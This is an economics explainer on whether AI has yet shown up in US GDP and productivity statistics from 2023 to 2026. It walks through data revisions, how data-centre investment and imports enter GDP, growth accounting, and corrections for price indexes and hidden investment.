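Since the start of 2023, about a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the American economy has mostly grown faster than 2% a year, which economists at the San Francisco Fed consider its long-run trend. Over the same period, companies have invested heavily in AI, and the best models have become far more capable. After the usual corrections, the growth figures don't show that AI is already speeding up growth, as some people conclude, or that AI has had little effect, as others argue from growth of 2% or 3%.

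### The raw figures and their revisions

Real GDP grew by 2.9% in 2023 and, according to Quartz, by 2.8% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025. These figures predate a general revision in September 2026. Forecasters expect growth of about 2.6% in 2026, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026).

Labour productivity looks more impressive, because employment has hardly grown. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, calculates that output per hour in American business rose by 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026. It had risen by 1.5% a year from 2005 to 2022 and by 3.3% from 1996 to 2004.

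The table shows growth in the latest quarters at annual rates, meaning how much each quantity would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. The last column is Fernald's TFP series, corrected for utilisation.

| Quarter | Real GDP | Output per hour | Utilisation-adjusted TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, third | 4.4% | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| 2025, fourth | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| 2026, first | 2.5% | 0.1% | −2.1% |
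| 2026, second | 2.2% | 1.2% | −2.2% |
| 2026, third | 4.3% | 3.6% | – |

The columns aren't exactly comparable. The TFP figures and the first four figures for output per hour come from the San Francisco Fed's August 2026 edition of the series. That series covers only the business sector, so it leaves out the government shutdown that held back GDP in late 2025. The last figure for output per hour comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

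Revisions to single quarters have been large. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) first estimated growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 1.4%, then at 0.7%, and finally at 0.5% in *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). In September 2026, BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate)* raised growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.5% to 2.2%. In November, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. The productivity figure of 3.6% still relies on the lower third-quarter estimate, so it will probably rise by about a percentage point if the count of hours doesn't change.

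### How data centres enter GDP

Spending on data centres and software counts as investment, which is one of the parts of GDP:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion. It pays American firms $4 billion for the building and power supply, and imports $6 billion of servers and chips. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion. Imports are subtracted because GDP measures production in the United States, and the servers were made abroad. If the company spends another $10 billion in the same way the following year, it adds nothing to that year's growth, because its spending has not increased. Imports offset less of the investment in software, since much of its cost is the pay of American programmers.

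Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, published the best-known high estimate in September 2025. He calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of GDP but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of 2025. The rest of GDP grew at an annual rate of 0.1%.

Growth in that half-year was only about 1.6% at an annual rate, so 92% of it is about 1.5 percentage points. Furman's categories also include ordinary office laptops and payroll software, and his calculation does not subtract imports. If half of the additional spending went on imports, the contribution falls to about 0.75 points, and if nine tenths did, it falls to about 0.15 points. Furman pointed out that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, which would have helped other industries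 grow.

Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, estimated that AI investment contributed practically nothing to growth in 2025, because so much of the money paid for equipment made in Taiwan and South Korea. He and Furman can both be right, because Furman measured the increase in American companies' technology purchases, while Hatzius measured the resulting increase in American production.

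Economists at Goldman Sachs have also argued that official GDP leaves out part of the AI boom because of how statisticians classify chips. A chip inside a phone is an intermediate good, and the price of the phone already includes it. A chip in a data centre is a long-lived machine, so its purchase should count as investment. If statisticians treat it as an intermediate good, they record no investment, and GDP is $1 billion too low for every $1 billion of chips bought, whether the chips are made in America or imported. Imported chips should have no net effect on GDP, but the accounts subtract the import without adding the investment.

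Goldman Sachs estimated in 2025 that AI had added about $160 billion to American output since 2022, of which official GDP included only about $45 billion. The missing $115 billion equals 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of annual growth. An error of that size matters in a dispute over whether AI investment added 0.1 or 0.3 points to growth, but correcting it would not raise ordinary growth to the level of a boom.

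The offset is visible in the 2026 figures. In the second quarter, consumer spending and private investment in buildings, equipment and software together grew by 4.6%. They equal a little over 85% of GDP, so they would have added about 4 points to growth if Americans had produced everything they bought, but GDP grew by 2.2%. Imports account for much of the gap, though not all of them were for AI, and changes in inventories also affect it.

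In the third quarter the same purchases grew by 5.8% and GDP by 4.3%. Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics, quoted in RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026), attributed the strong quarter to a "rampant AI boom" and to improvement elsewhere in the economy.

None of these contributions is evidence that AI makes anyone more productive. Building a data centre adds to GDP, just as building a stadium does, even if the owners never find a use for it.

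### Taking out inputs and the business cycle

Once a data centre is running, growth accounting counts it as capital. Li splits growth in output per hour into contributions from inputs, utilisation and TFP. The table's figures are in percentage points a year, and the approximate ones are calculated from her totals.

| | 2005–2022 | Early 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 1.5 | 2.5 |
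| More capital per hour and higher utilisation | about 0.7 | 1.3 |
| A more skilled and experienced workforce | about 0.3 | about 0.5 |
| TFP | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Growth in output per hour rose by one percentage point, but TFP accounts for only about 0.2 points of that. Most of the rest came from investment and from using workers and machines harder. Even the 0.2 points depend on comparing recent TFP growth with a weak period. Recent TFP growth of 0.7% a year is not fast compared with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' average of 0.9% since 1987, although the bureau's method differs slightly.

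Over the year to mid-2026, the correction for utilisation matters even more. Output per hour grew by 2.0%, capital by 3.0% and hours worked by 0.4%. With a capital share of 0.35, additional capital per hour contributed

0.35 × (3.0 − 0.4) ≈ 0.9 percentage points

which leaves about 1.1% for TFP. The San Francisco Fed estimates that utilisation rose by 1.5%, so corrected TFP fell by 0.4%. Someone who stopped after removing inputs would find respectable technological progress, and someone who also removed the cycle would find none.

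The fall in the first half of 2026 is a reason to distrust the estimate for that period, because businesses probably did not get worse at producing things. The estimate uses hours per worker to detect changes in effort, and it was made before second-quarter GDP was revised up. A three-year average is less sensitive to such errors.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) addresses the noise with a statistical model that assumes productivity growth switches between long periods of fast and slow growth. The model estimates a 57% probability that the economy was in a fast period at the end of 2025 based on labour productivity, and a 21% probability based on corrected TFP.

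Labour productivity also pulled ahead of TFP in the mid-1990s, before the gains from computers were clear. When the bank ran its model with data only up to 1997, the probabilities were rising but inconclusive, even though a boom had already begun. This is a good reason not to treat 21% as proof that nothing is happening, but it is weaker evidence that a boom is coming, because one episode can't show how often this pattern leads to one.

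### Adding back what the statistics may miss

Software prices show how much the deflator can matter. In its 2026 annual update, BEA replaced the consumer price index it had used for some software with a composite that also covers games, hosting and other IT services. In November, revised software prices from the Bureau of Labor Statistics led the upward revision to third-quarter investment, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). The revision raised current-dollar GDP growth by 0.6 points and real growth by 0.9, so about a third of the change in real growth came from lower estimated prices.

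Real output may become harder to measure. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, suggests that software has become more expensive partly because it now includes AI features. If the price index doesn't adjust for those features, official statistics will understate real output.

For the economy as a whole, Aghion and colleagues found that price indexes missed about half a point of growth a year long before generative AI. That error cancels in a comparison with 2005–2022 unless it has grown. If AI had doubled it, recent TFP growth would be 0.5 points too low, so 0 to 0.5 is a generous range. (Korinek and McKelvey's much larger estimates, of 2 and 4 points, are upper bounds.)

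TFP is meant to reflect spending shares, so it doesn't need correcting for AI's small share of spending. The shares do affect how much TFP growth to expect from AI. Acemoglu's estimate implies less than 0.07 percentage points a year, and Aghion and Bunel's implies about 0.7.

The delay between investing in AI and benefiting from it could hide more TFP growth. Suppose AI infrastructure built in America is worth 0.8% of GDP and investment in it grows 20 percentage points a year faster than the existing stock. If firms match each recorded dollar with a dollar of unrecorded training and reorganisation, the J-curve formula implies that the statistics understate TFP growth by 0.8% × 20, or 0.16 percentage points.

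If firms spent nine unrecorded dollars for each recorded one, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues assumed for software, the error would be 1.4 points. But firms would then be spending about 7% of GDP, or more than $2 trillion a year, on reorganising around AI. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found in a survey of American executives that many firms use AI but few use it deeply, which is hard to reconcile with so much spending. A range of 0 to 0.3 points seems more reasonable. The upper end is the historical correction for software and hardware after 2004.

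A possible error in the other direction would make measured productivity growth too high. Employers generally include unauthorised immigrants in the headcount they report to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau later adjusts its totals to match unemployment insurance records, which require names and Social Security numbers and so omit many of these workers. According to The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026*, this may bias the productivity figures. If, for illustration, the adjustment removed an extra 0.3% of hours each year, labour productivity growth would be overstated by 0.3 percentage points and TFP growth by about 0.2.

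| Step, early 2023 to mid-2026 | Change (points a year) | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | | 2.5 |
| Subtract capital and utilisation | −1.3 | 1.2 |
| Subtract changes in the workforce | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| Subtract TFP growth at its 2005–2022 rate | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Allow for uncounted hours | −0.2 to 0 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Allow for larger errors in price indexes | 0 to +0.5 | 0 to 0.7 |
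| Allow for AI's spending share | 0 | 0 to 0.7 |
| Allow for hidden investment | 0 to +0.3 | 0 to 1.0 |

The last figure is the additional TFP growth that could be due to AI, or to anything else that has changed since 2022, such as the recovery from the pandemic or the many new businesses founded since then. The upper end requires two large errors in the same direction, so the true figure is probably well below 1.0. AI could in principle have contributed more than the upper end if other technological progress had slowed, but there is no particular sign of that.

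### Who attributes the gains to AI

Carollo and colleagues judge that AI has had a small effect on total productivity so far, and say the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. Li reaches a similar view by comparing industries. If AI had caused the acceleration, the industries that use it most should have contributed most of the increase. Surveys find the highest adoption in professional services, information, finance and education. Professional services contributed more to productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 than before the pandemic, by a wider margin than other industries, but information, finance and education did not.

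Li's comparison is the best direct test in these figures, but it has gaps. Statisticians measure the output of schools and banks poorly. And if the price index for software misses improvements, part of a software company's gain may appear in its customers' figures.

The economist Alex Imas disagrees. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas, 2026), an essay he updates as evidence arrives, previously said that gains in individual tasks were not yet visible in national data. He changed his mind in March after a large upward revision to productivity. The revision makes faster productivity growth more credible, but it doesn't identify AI as the cause.

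Executives also give a more optimistic picture of AI than the national figures do. In a survey by Baslandze and colleagues, executives report that AI has made their firms more productive, but the measured gains are smaller than they perceive. The gains seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, which Acemoglu's formula leaves out. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* criticizes some estimates based on time saved for assuming that workers use every spare minute productively.

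Federal Reserve policymakers mostly talk about AI's potential. Daly (2026), in *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR’s Policy Forum*, described a "technology-driven growth boom" but added that AI's effect on productivity did not yet look as large as electricity's. Rugaber (2026), in *Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, reports that the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, said in November that AI could speed up the discovery of new ideas and so keep growth well above its historical average. Many of his colleagues were more worried that data-centre construction was raising the prices of chips, electricity and copper.

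### Claims the figures can and cannot test

TFP has grown too slowly for AI to have already transformed American output. If AI had raised what businesses produce from the same inputs by 10% since early 2023, that alone would have made TFP grow by about 3% a year. Measured TFP growth was 0.7% a year, and the most generous corrections for prices and hidden investment raise it only to 1.5%.

They also rule out the claim that AI has had no economic effect. Companies have built many data centres, and Carollo and colleagues find that the demand for components and the rise in software prices were large enough to raise overall inflation.

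Between these extremes, the final range in the table is consistent with both an AI contribution of 0.07 points a year, as Acemoglu's estimate implies, and one ten times as large. A few more years of data would narrow the range, particularly if the heaviest users of AI began to outperform similar firms.

The figures are almost no help in judging whether AI research is fast or slow. Suppose AI has truly added 0.2 points a year to TFP growth, and would have added 0.1 if models had improved half as quickly. The difference of 0.1 points is a ninth of November's revision to a single quarter of GDP. Faster research inside a laboratory might not appear at all, because national accountants value the research a company does for itself at cost. If researchers at OpenAI made twice as many discoveries with the same pay and computing power, recorded research output would stay the same until the company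 sold something based on them.

GDP growth could soon mislead people in the other direction, by understating AI progress. If companies spent the same amount on data centres in 2027 as in 2026, that spending would add nothing to GDP growth, but AI developers would still gain at least another year's worth of new chips. Forecasters expect American growth to slow to between 1.9% and 2.5% in 2027, partly because AI investment may rise more slowly, and some people will probably take the slowdown as a sign that AI has stalled.
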